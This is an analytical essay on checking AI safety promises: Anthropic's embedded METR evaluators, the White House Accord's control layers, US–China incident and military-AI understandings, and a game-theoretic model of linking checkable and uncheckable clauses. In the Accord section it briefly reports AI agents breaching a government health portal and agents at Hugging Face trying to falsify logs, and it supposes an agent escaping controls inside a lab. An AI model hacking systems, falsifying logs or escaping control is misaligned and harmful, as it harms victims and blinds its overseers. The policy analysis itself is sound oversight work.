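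Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had moved into the company. According to CNA, the METR team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

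Customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits to evaluators. The first two probably matter little for judging safety, but the architecture could matter a good deal, because a new one is one way to get more capability out of the same chips. Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. A company and its evaluators face the same trade-off between transparency and security as two states do.

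METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. These terms took some negotiating. CNA notes that Reuters reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

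METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run, so if it finds a breach, its main recourse is to publicize it. A damaging report might prompt customers, investors, employees or legislators to act, but METR couldn't force them to.

Anthropic has planned three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.

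Some security specialists doubt that the METR team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners, backed by decades of experience.

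Whether six people are enough depends on what they are looking for. Reading 300 incident reports would very probably expose a mistake that staff had made in 1% of all reports, but would have only about a 3% chance of exposing one that occurred in one report in 10,000. Both estimates assume that the evaluators can draw reports at random from a complete list. Six people could therefore probably establish whether Anthropic generally follows its stated practices, but they would be much less likely to find one serious violation that a few people had carefully hidden.

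Ensuring that evaluators are independent is also difficult, because the companies choose them. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften criticism. METR itself has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators couldn't see.

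OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. A month later this was still only a promise, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

For now, the evaluators are checking safety practices rather than pace. Anthropic has set up verification before it and its competitors have agreed on a limit to verify. An advantage of this order is that if the companies do agree on a limit, they will already know something about what evaluators can see and what they miss.

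### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses, which describe four layers of control inside each company:

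1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Only the company can see most of the monitoring, but the victims of a hack may notice it.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Outsiders might learn that the team exists, but not whether anyone listens to it.
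3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. The auditor's knowledge depends on the access that the company gives it.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor. The public can find out who sits on the committee, but not how searching its questions are.

The promise about hacking is unusual because people outside the company can sometimes discover a breach without any access. For example, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to a report on US–China talks by VOA, the American state broadcaster. But agents can hide what they do, and those that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs. A victim who finds an intruder also has to work out whose model it was.

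The third layer resembles Amodei's evaluators, and he has said that the accord advocates similar steps, but it is much looser. An auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company has prepared would seem to satisfy it, as would an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each of the six companies could hire a different auditor to test different things, and nobody would be able to compare the results. The signatories promise to meet and develop common standards, which may reduce this problem in time.

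The companies accepted no limit on how capable their models can be or how quickly they can improve them. Even an excellent audit would therefore show only that a company's controls worked as it intended.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The signatories say only that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

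### Would a law make the promises easier to check?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and pacing the frontier. The first three would produce information about what companies are doing, and without it a regulator could hardly enforce the restrictions that the last two would place on them.

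A law could also set consequences for a breach, which none of the voluntary agreements does. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the essay, Amodei says that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Liability doesn't depend on inspectors, but it applies after the harm, and the injured party has to prove the case in court.

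Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but doubts that the first three principles would have enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard to game. He says xAI and Meta might game it, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too. Anthropic has already written a compliance document for SB 53, a Californian AI law, separate from its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz reads this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". He has a similar worry about tests. The main companies already run them, but running a test does not oblige a company to act on the result.

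The complaint about reports is persuasive, because a regulator can verify that a company has published a report with all the required headings, but not that its staff looked hard for bad news. Mowshowitz accepts that embedded evaluators would help, because they could compare the report with the records behind it. But he thinks the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived "contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic did not give METR access to its model architecture, which supports his view. This weakens the proposed speed limits in particular, since architecture is one of the things that an AI system might improve.

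He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. In the second essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. If inspectors could prove that China had stopped, the first reason would be much weaker, but the other two would still apply. It is therefore unclear how much Amodei's view of a pause, as opposed to a slowdown, would change if verification improved.

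Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes the incident hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up, but he would also keep export controls on chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other protections he has backed, including restrictions on chipmaking equipment and stronger defences against model theft. None of these protections depends on China keeping its promises. He proposes evaluators so that rival American companies can see one another's compliance, but with China he relies mostly on keeping the United States ahead.

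### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The oldest and narrowest of the three understandings dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They created no way to check this, and any attempt to do so would meet the same difficulties as checking the military clause in the Norland–Estmark treaty.

Trump and Xi established a dialogue in Washington in September 2026 "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's account also mentioned a mechanism for incidents and talks in November. Neither leader accepted a limit on AI development,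 and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Either government can check whether the dialogue takes place and whether someone answers the line. By mid-November the line wasn't yet working, and the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

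The gap in domestic reporting is easy to underestimate. Under the White House Accord, an American company's internal teams and auditors report to the company's board, so the US government could promise in good faith to tell China about serious incidents and then never learn of them itself.

Even if the channel worked, each side would have to trust the other to report incidents honestly. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might well notice and could then ask why Washington hadn't called. But China would probably never know if the same agent escaped its controls inside an American laboratory and stayed on American machines. If no call came, either nothing had happened or someone had kept it secret, and China couldn't tell which. A zero in the study of the 2023 commitments is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that a company broke a commitment or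 that it didn't say whether it had kept it.

The channel can still be useful. Its main purpose is to prevent an accident from looking like an attack, and a state whose AI agent has just shut down a foreign hospital has a strong reason to explain itself quickly. The channel is likely to work best for incidents that the other side would discover anyway. It will be less useful for learning about dangerous behaviour inside a rival's laboratories, since by reporting it the rival would reveal both its failures and its progress. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information.

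The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The following day he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

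Without a text, it isn't clear what Trump and Xi promised. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes an interview in which Bessent described the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack by 500 drones and the drones then chose their own targets, the attack would break the first version but satisfy the last. Whether it would break the second depends on whether the general's order is enough to make the action not "autonomous".

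In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026, citing Xinhua). This wording is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't confined to the military. It could also be stricter, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

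Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. With a written definition, each side's officers would know what their government had promised, and the other side could cite specific wording in a complaint, though the definition would not let either side inspect the other's command posts. As things stand, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement, even if it knew exactly what the other's forces had done, and the two leaders announced no consequence for breaking it.

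At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreeing to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). On AI, Trump told reporters on 20 November only that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

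So far, the two governments' promises to each other concern behaviour that neither can observe. They leave out chips, which the two governments compete over and which are the easiest part of the AI industry to verify because both sides could count them. The United States deals with chips through export controls, which it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and through agreements with partner countries. Shortly before the summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reports. Better records of where chips go would help inspectors under a future treaty.

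### Which agreements mix the two kinds of promise?

In the table below, a promise counts as checkable if someone other than its maker could tell whether it was kept, even if nobody is responsible for checking. By that generous standard, most of the agreements contain both checkable and uncheckable promises. The two with only uncheckable promises are both about human control of weapons.

| Agreement | What others can check | What others must take on trust | Kind |
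|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Reward schemes, marks on AI-generated content, published reports | Weight security, influence of safety teams | Mixed |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | That it publishes risk reports | That the reports are candid, and that it judges its safeguards and its lead fairly | Mixed |
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | METR can check its own access and many of the company's practices | Work that METR isn't shown or hasn't time to examine | Mixed |
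| OpenAI's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | Whether evaluators arrive, and what access they get | Work outside that access | Mixed, but still only a promise in mid-October |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Whether each company has an outside auditor and a board committee | That the controls work and the audits are searching | Mixed |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Nothing | That humans control the decision to use them | Only promises nobody can check |
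| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Whether the talks happen and the line works | That each side reports its incidents honestly | Mixed |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing | That humans stay involved in military decisions | Only promises nobody can check |

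## Does a package make agreement easier to reach?

The main reason to expect a package to help is that it lets parties trade, each giving way on one issue to gain on another. If Norland cares most about Estmark's chips and Estmark cares most about Norland's research, they may accept two clauses together even though each state would refuse one of them on its own. Most AI agreements so far are mixed, but hardly any are trades of this kind.

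Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linking issues can benefit both sides, although most of the linkages that governments had publicly proposed looked to them like attempts by a country with power over one issue to get its way on others. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something that negotiators choose. Adding an issue can make a deal possible or improve one that was already possible. It can also let one side gain at the other's expense, or prevent a deal that both sides would have signed.

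### Two bad deals can make a good one

Suppose each clause binds only one state. Under the chip clause, Estmark admits inspectors who count its chips. Under the research clause, Norland stops work on certain algorithms. The numbers below are invented, and zero means no agreement.

| | Norland | Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chip clause alone | +5 | −2 |
| Research clause alone | −2 | +5 |
| Both clauses | +3 | +3 |

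Estmark would reject the chip clause alone and Norland would reject the research clause alone, but each gains 3 from the pair. The trade works because each state gains from a different clause. If Norland gained 5 from each clause and Estmark lost 2 from each, adding the second clause would only double Estmark's loss.

A package also helps by committing both states on the same day. If Estmark instead admitted the inspectors now and left research for later talks, Norland would already have what it wanted, and the only clause left to negotiate would make Norland worse off by 2. Estmark would therefore be unwise to go first.

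### What an uncheckable promise is worth

Norland will know whether its inspectors get in, but Estmark won't know whether Norland has stopped the research. Suppose Estmark puts the probability that Norland keeps its promise at p, and a broken promise is worth nothing to Estmark. The package is then worth 5p − 2 to Estmark, which is a gain of 1 at 60% and zero at 40%. Below 40% Estmark rejects the package, even if Norland would have kept its promise and both would have been better off.

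The break-even probability is what Estmark gives up divided by what it hopes to get, here 2/5, or 40%. If Estmark loses only 1 from inspections, because the inspectors' equipment reveals fewer secrets, 20% is enough. If it loses 4, it needs to be 80% sure. Better technology for counting chips can therefore make the research clause easier to accept, even though it doesn't detect secret research, because Estmark risks less by trusting Norland.

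The 40% figure is probably too low for a real agreement. A state that believes a rival has stopped may slow its own work, and then being deceived is worse than having no agreement. If deception lowers Estmark's payoff by 1, in addition to what it loses from the inspections, its break-even probability rises to 50%.

Norland could make up for a weak promise with something Estmark can check. If Estmark sees a 30% chance that Norland will keep its research promise, the package leaves Estmark half a point worse off, and a tariff cut worth 1 point to Estmark would turn that loss into a gain. But if Estmark doesn't believe the promise, Norland has to compensate it for the full burden of the inspections with tariff cuts or something similar. The deal then trades chip inspections for tariff cuts, and the research clause contributes nothing.

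A generous offer also doesn't prove that Norland is honest. An honest Norland gains 3 from the original package, while a Norland that plans to cheat gains 5 because it never gives up the research. A cheating Norland could therefore make any concession that an honest one could and still gain from the deal. Estmark needs another reason to believe the promise, such as a penalty for Norland if it is caught cheating.

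### The evidence from military alliances

It is hard to tell whether linkage helps because governments rarely record the deals they failed to make, and a list of signed treaties leaves out the packages that collapsed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined new data on failed European alliance negotiations with an existing database of alliances that states did form. He then used matching, a statistical method, to compare negotiations that included an offer of trade concessions with otherwise similar negotiations that did not.

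Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of an alliance. Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that economic offers in the same period raised the chance by 36 percentage points. An effect of that size would raise a negotiation's chance of success from 40% to 76%.

That is a large effect, but it doesn't hold for every period. A follow-up article, *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013), found no positive effect of trade offers between 1815 and 1859. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody recorded. A government that badly wants an alliance may be more likely both to offer trade and to compromise on everything else. In that case, at least some of the effect attributed to the offer would come from the government's eagerness. Poast's later book emphasises other causes. According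 to a summary in an ISSF review forum, alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom they would fight and how, and to fail when they disagree and have attractive alternatives.

These results are hard to apply directly to AI for two reasons. Prospective allies usually share an enemy, whereas the United States and China would each be negotiating with the rival it fears. And the added incentive in Poast's cases was trade, which is fairly easy to check, since an exporter soon finds out whether the other country has cut its tariffs. His results therefore give some support to adding tariff cuts to a deal on chip inspections, but much less to adding a research promise that nobody can check.

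Studies of other kinds of linkage have had mixed results, according to Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*. Negotiators in global trade organisations have opened up agricultural markets faster by linking farming to other issues, but there is little sign that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade. European Union governments often reach consensus even when a majority would do, which *Levels of Linkage* attributes to trade-offs within an agreement rather than across several agreements. This is only weak support for putting AI commitments in a single treaty, because EU governments bargain with each other constantly and have courts to enforce the results.

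### What a bigger package costs

Each issue added to a deal brings in more people who can block the deal. A deal confined to counting chips might need the approval of the two defence ministries. If it also covers tariffs and export licences, each country's trade ministry and legislature will want a say too. If each body has an independent 10% chance of refusing, a deal that needs two approvals passes 81% of the time, and one that needs six passes 53% of the time.

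A package can also win over a domestic opponent, which this arithmetic leaves out. Musgrave models a president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. Congress blocks any change on one issue and the foreign government blocks any change on another, so separate talks fail. A combined proposal can give each of them enough on one issue to accept a loss on the other. For example, an American president might more easily get a chip treaty through the Senate if the deal also gave American farmers access to foreign markets.

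Whoever controls the agenda can also use linkage to coerce. Musgrave describes how the Nixon administration got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the limits to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Japan disliked the terms but accepted them because it wanted Okinawa back. The administration refused to make a similar link with Taiwan, although it faced similar textile competition and had similar leverage there. Washington could treat Japan this way because Japan depended on it for security, and it would have much less success with China.

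Large packages can also block clauses that would have passed alone. The European Union wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to negotiate rules on investment, competition, government purchasing and customs procedures alongside its main trade talks. Many developing countries objected, and the WTO's meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003, though governments were also divided over farming. The next year the members dropped the first three subjects and kept customs procedures, on which they reached an agreement in 2013.

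Formal models don't settle whether tying issues together makes agreement easier. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) examines a rule that agreements between countries must cover both trade and pollution. Depending on the circumstances, the rule can make wide cooperation easier, make it harder or have no effect. Tying issues together also takes time and effort. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note that the people who did most to promote linkage, Sebenius and the pair Tollison and Willett, all stressed that it makes negotiations more expensive to conduct.

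### Reykjavik and the missiles that had to wait

The best-known case of hostage-taking in arms control began in Reykjavik in October 1986. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear arsenals and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But Gorbachev would accept these reductions only as part of a package in which the United States also confined its Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build defences against nuclear missiles, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

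The two sides mostly agreed about the missiles in Europe, but the missiles stayed in place because of a dispute over missile defence. Sebenius's framework fits the case well. A deal on intermediate-range missiles was possible on its own, but adding missile defence to the negotiation prevented it because Reagan valued his programme more than the cuts.

Some people in Moscow came to think the link was a mistake. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should drop it, because an attacker could overcome missile defences for far less than they cost to build. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would make a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles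 with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Moscow kept linking long-range missiles to missile defence until 1989, and the two governments did not sign a treaty on long-range missiles until 1991.

The package did achieve something. At Reykjavik each leader learned how far the other would go, and the INF negotiators built on that. Gorbachev may also have needed to try linking missile cuts to limits on SDI before he could tell his own military that the link had failed. But once it was clear that Reagan wouldn't accept those limits, holding back a missile deal gained Moscow nothing.

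Norland could make the same mistake by refusing to sign the chip clause until Estmark accepts a research ban. It would be in a worse position than Gorbachev. Reagan objected to the limit on missile defence itself, not to the difficulty of checking it, and the United States could hardly have tested such weapons in space unnoticed. If Estmark accepted the research ban, Norland would still not know whether Estmark was complying.

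### Which issues belong together

The Law of the Sea is the usual counterexample, because its negotiators kept the package together and reached agreement. From 1973 to 1982, a United Nations conference negotiated one text on nearly every use of the oceans. Coastal states wanted to control the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Naval powers wanted to keep free passage through straits, and developing countries wanted a share of the wealth of the deep seabed. The delegates treated all of this as a single bargain. The resulting convention doesn't let states opt out of individual parts, apart from a few exceptions named in the text. About 170 parties have joined it.

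Even this package had to be revised. Reagan rejected the rules on seabed mining, and most other industrial countries stayed out for the same reason. The convention came into force only in November 1994, 21 years after the conference's first session and a few months after governments agreed to rewrite those rules. The United States has still not joined.

The political scientist Ernst Haas wrote about these talks while they were still going on. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, separates linkages by what connects the issues:

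- Tactical linkage joins issues that have nothing to do with each other, purely for bargaining advantage. Norland might refuse to discuss chips until Estmark buys more of its beef.
- Substantive linkage joins issues because the parties understand that one affects the other. A limit on training runs and a limit on algorithmic research belong together in this sense, since better algorithms weaken the first limit.
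- Fragmented linkage holds together a coalition whose members share a broad goal but disagree about how to reach it. A group of states might all want "safe AI" while some worry about weapons and others about jobs.

The categories overlap in practice. Haas notes that Robert Rothstein saw a 1970s UN commodities programme as tactical, because its only purpose was to keep a very mixed group of developing countries together.

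Haas thought the Law of the Sea negotiators had packaged their issues prematurely. In a passage quoted in *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a post on the blog Still More Complicated, he says that weaker states had chosen the package as a strategy, and that the issues had little in common except the water. The post says he was badly wrong. Coastal states were claiming ever more of the sea, and other governments feared that any limited right would become a stepping stone to full control. A state with mining rights might send warships to protect its mine, then begin to stop foreign vessels, so governments that feared this could not settle fishing, mining and passage one at a time.

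The post is persuasive about coastal waters, where each right affected the others, but less so about the deep seabed, which lies far from any coast and where the dispute was mostly over money and technology. The seabed provisions also kept the industrial countries out of the treaty for more than a decade, which suggests that Haas was partly right.

Musgrave doubts that issues need any natural connection, and the Okinawa bargain supports his view, since textiles have nothing to do with military bases. A tactical link can get a treaty signed, but it may be easier to break later because either side can drop the beef terms without affecting the chip terms. For Norland and Estmark, there is a stronger case for putting the training and research clauses in one text, although it is awkward that only the training clause could become checkable.

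### What could pay for access to data centres?

Two states may agree to reciprocal inspections without any added incentive if both gain about equally, but the United States and China might not. A leading developer has more secrets to lose to inspectors, while a country with fewer chips may fear that a treaty will freeze its disadvantage. If China sees inspections as a net loss, the United States could offer something else that China wants. The table gives judgements about what each offer would do.

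| Offer | Could Washington withdraw it? | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | It could stop new sales, but not recover chips already delivered | Legal sales leave records, which make chips easier to count |
| Looser controls on chipmaking equipment | It could withhold parts and servicing, but the machines would stay | China could make more chips that foreign suppliers' records don't show |
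| Use of American models on American servers | Yes, at once | None on chip counts, though the servers would keep a record of use |
| Lower tariffs | Yes, though domestic law may slow it | None |

In return, China might declare its data centres, let inspectors count the chips in them or, later, accept monitoring of large training runs. Washington should probably ask for things it can check. If it sold advanced chips in return for a promise to stop secret research, it would give up something of certain value for something of doubtful value, which is Estmark's problem in the worked example.

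MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue against any such trade. Writing in July for Brookings, an American think tank, they say the AI safety talks should not cover export controls or Chinese access to American models. They specifically reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for restraints on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

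MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the American and Chinese governments to meet regularly rather than negotiate. The experts would compare how they test models and how they reduce a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt the measures it thought worthwhile, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They see the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons as an example. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons.

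One concern is that larger disputes would crowd out the safety talks. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, but putting chips on the agenda would make the same drift more likely.

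Domestic politics is another obstacle. Some members of Congress want much tighter chip controls, and a safety dialogue that made those controls negotiable would give them a reason to oppose it. Offering model access would be no easier politically. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so they could strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they quote Paul Triolo's view that offering it is now "politically radioactive" in the United States.

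They apply the same rule to American demands, arguing that Washington shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is the job of export controls. If Washington pressed China to restrict open-source models, Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its industry. Applying the rule to both sides makes their position more even-handed than a refusal to give anything away.

One argument for a trade is that parallel action can't produce some commitments, because a government acting for its own reasons will take only the steps that benefit it whatever the other does. In the worked example, Estmark loses 2 from the chip clause alone and Norland loses 2 from the research clause alone, so parallel action would produce neither. Parallel action could spread better safety tests, since a country gains from testing its own models, but it is much less likely to open a data centre to a rival's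 inspectors.

Another advantage of offering chips in return for inspections is that the United States could attach conditions to the sale. It could sell only to declared sites, or require features that report the chips' location. Smuggled chips come with no such conditions. But China could expel the inspectors the day after a delivery, and the chips would keep working for years. Selling in small batches would limit that loss without removing it. The package also fails, however much China wants the chips, if selling them harms the United States more than inspections help it. This would be true if inspections were worth 4 to the United States and the lost security were worth 5. People who think America's lead in chips is its main protection will put the loss at least that high.

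Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes a position between these two. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants AI safety agreements that would place some constraints on China and modest ones on the United States. He would leave export controls out of the talks and tighten them. This keeps the package small and its contents closely related. But China may well conclude that it is better off without an agreement if it has to accept real limits in return for only modest American ones while the export controls grow stricter.

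McGuire also argues that tougher controls need not prevent cooperation on safety, and the Shenzhen summit provides some support for this. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI there even though Washington had just tightened its chip controls. But that understanding required little sacrifice from either government. Letting foreign inspectors count chips would be a much bigger concession, and Beijing may not agree to it while Washington is restricting how many chips it can buy.

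## Can a verified commitment make an unverifiable one credible?

Suppose Norland and Estmark sign a deal with only a chip clause and a research clause, each binding both states. If an alarm about secret research would end both clauses, Estmark has more to lose by cheating on research, but its chance of getting caught stays the same. If that chance is too low, Estmark will cheat anyway, and Norland will have put working chip inspections at risk without preventing secret research.

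### When does keeping a promise pay?

Economists study such promises with a repeated game, a model in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) uses one to study treaties that link trade to environmental policy. No higher authority can punish a government that breaks a treaty, so a government complies only while it would lose more from other governments' retaliation than it would gain by cheating.

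Five quantities decide whether Estmark keeps its research promise:

- g is what Estmark gains by breaking the promise for one period.
- q is the probability of an alarm if Estmark cheats.
- f is the probability of a false alarm, one that goes off although Estmark hasn't cheated.
- δ (delta), the discount factor, is how much Estmark values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. At 0.5, it values next period's benefit half as much.
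- W is the value, at the start of the next period, of all the cooperation that an alarm would end.

If Estmark keeps its promise, cooperation survives into the next period with probability 1 − f. If it cheats, it gains g, but cooperation survives with probability 1 − q. Cheating therefore costs Estmark an extra q − f chance of losing W, and it keeps the promise if

g ≤ (q − f) · δ · W

If Estmark doesn't benefit from cheating once, it doesn't benefit from cheating repeatedly either, because it faces the same choice every period. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because an alarm that goes off 60% of the time whether or not Estmark cheats gives it no reason to comply.

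Linking the clauses increases W but does not change q or f, because Norland's inspectors and spies know no more about Estmark's laboratories than before.

### The example in numbers

Let δ be 0.5. The chip clause is worth 5 a period to Estmark, which could gain 2 by breaking it. The research clause is worth 3 a period to Estmark, which could gain 4 by breaking it. Inspectors catch every violation of the chip clause and never raise a false alarm about it. Norland keeps its promises, and an alarm ends cooperation permanently.

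When δ is 0.5, a benefit that arrives every period starting next period is worth one period's benefit today, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Estmark therefore loses 5 if the chip clause ends and 3 if the research clause ends.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating | Loss if an alarm ends the deal | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip clause alone | 2 | 5 | 40%, and inspectors provide 100% |
| Research clause alone | 4 | 3 | More than 100%, so the promise fails |
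| Research clause linked to the chip clause | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| The same link with 10% false alarms | 4 | About 7.3 | 65% |

On its own, the research clause fails even with perfect detection, because Estmark gains 4 by breaking it and loses only 3 when caught. Linking it to the chip clause raises that loss to 8, so the research clause holds if Norland has at least a 50% chance of noticing a breach. If Estmark broke both promises, it would gain 6 but certainly lose 8.

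False alarms raise the required detection rate because they shrink the gap between q and f, and because they make the future of the deal less valuable, since a false alarm may end it. In this example, each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by 1.5 points.

If the false-alarm rate is above about 14%, better detection can't make the package credible. At 20%, for instance, Estmark would gain 6 by breaking both promises and lose only about 5.3. Estmark would have kept the chip clause on its own, but linking it to a system with so many false alarms gives Estmark a reason to break that clause too.

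### When detection is too weak

If Norland has only a 30% chance of noticing secret research, Estmark's expected loss from cheating under the linked deal is 2.4. That is less than the 4 it gains, so it cheats. Each period there is then a 30% chance that an alarm ends the whole deal, including the chip inspections that were working. This lowers the value of the chip clause from 10 to about 7.7, or 5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). If the two states had kept the clauses separate, the research promise would still have failed, but the chip clause would have kept its full value.

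Increasing the package's value to Estmark further could make up for weak detection, though the necessary increase may be very large. The rumours and interviews described earlier raised an alarm 30% of the time if Estmark cheated and 10% of the time if it didn't. At those rates, the package would need to be worth 22 a period to Estmark instead of 8. Tariff cuts or chip sales might supply some of the difference, but Norland would be giving up a great deal to support a promise it can hardly check.

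The results also depend heavily on patience. With the same rumours and interviews, the research promise would hold on its own if δ were at least 0.95, and from about 0.77 if it were linked to the chip clause. But above about 0.86, the linked package is worth less than the chip clause alone, even if Estmark keeps every promise. A patient state expects the chip clause to last a very long time, so it has more to lose from a false alarm that ends it. Linkage would therefore work and be worth using only if δ were between roughly 0.77 and 0.86.

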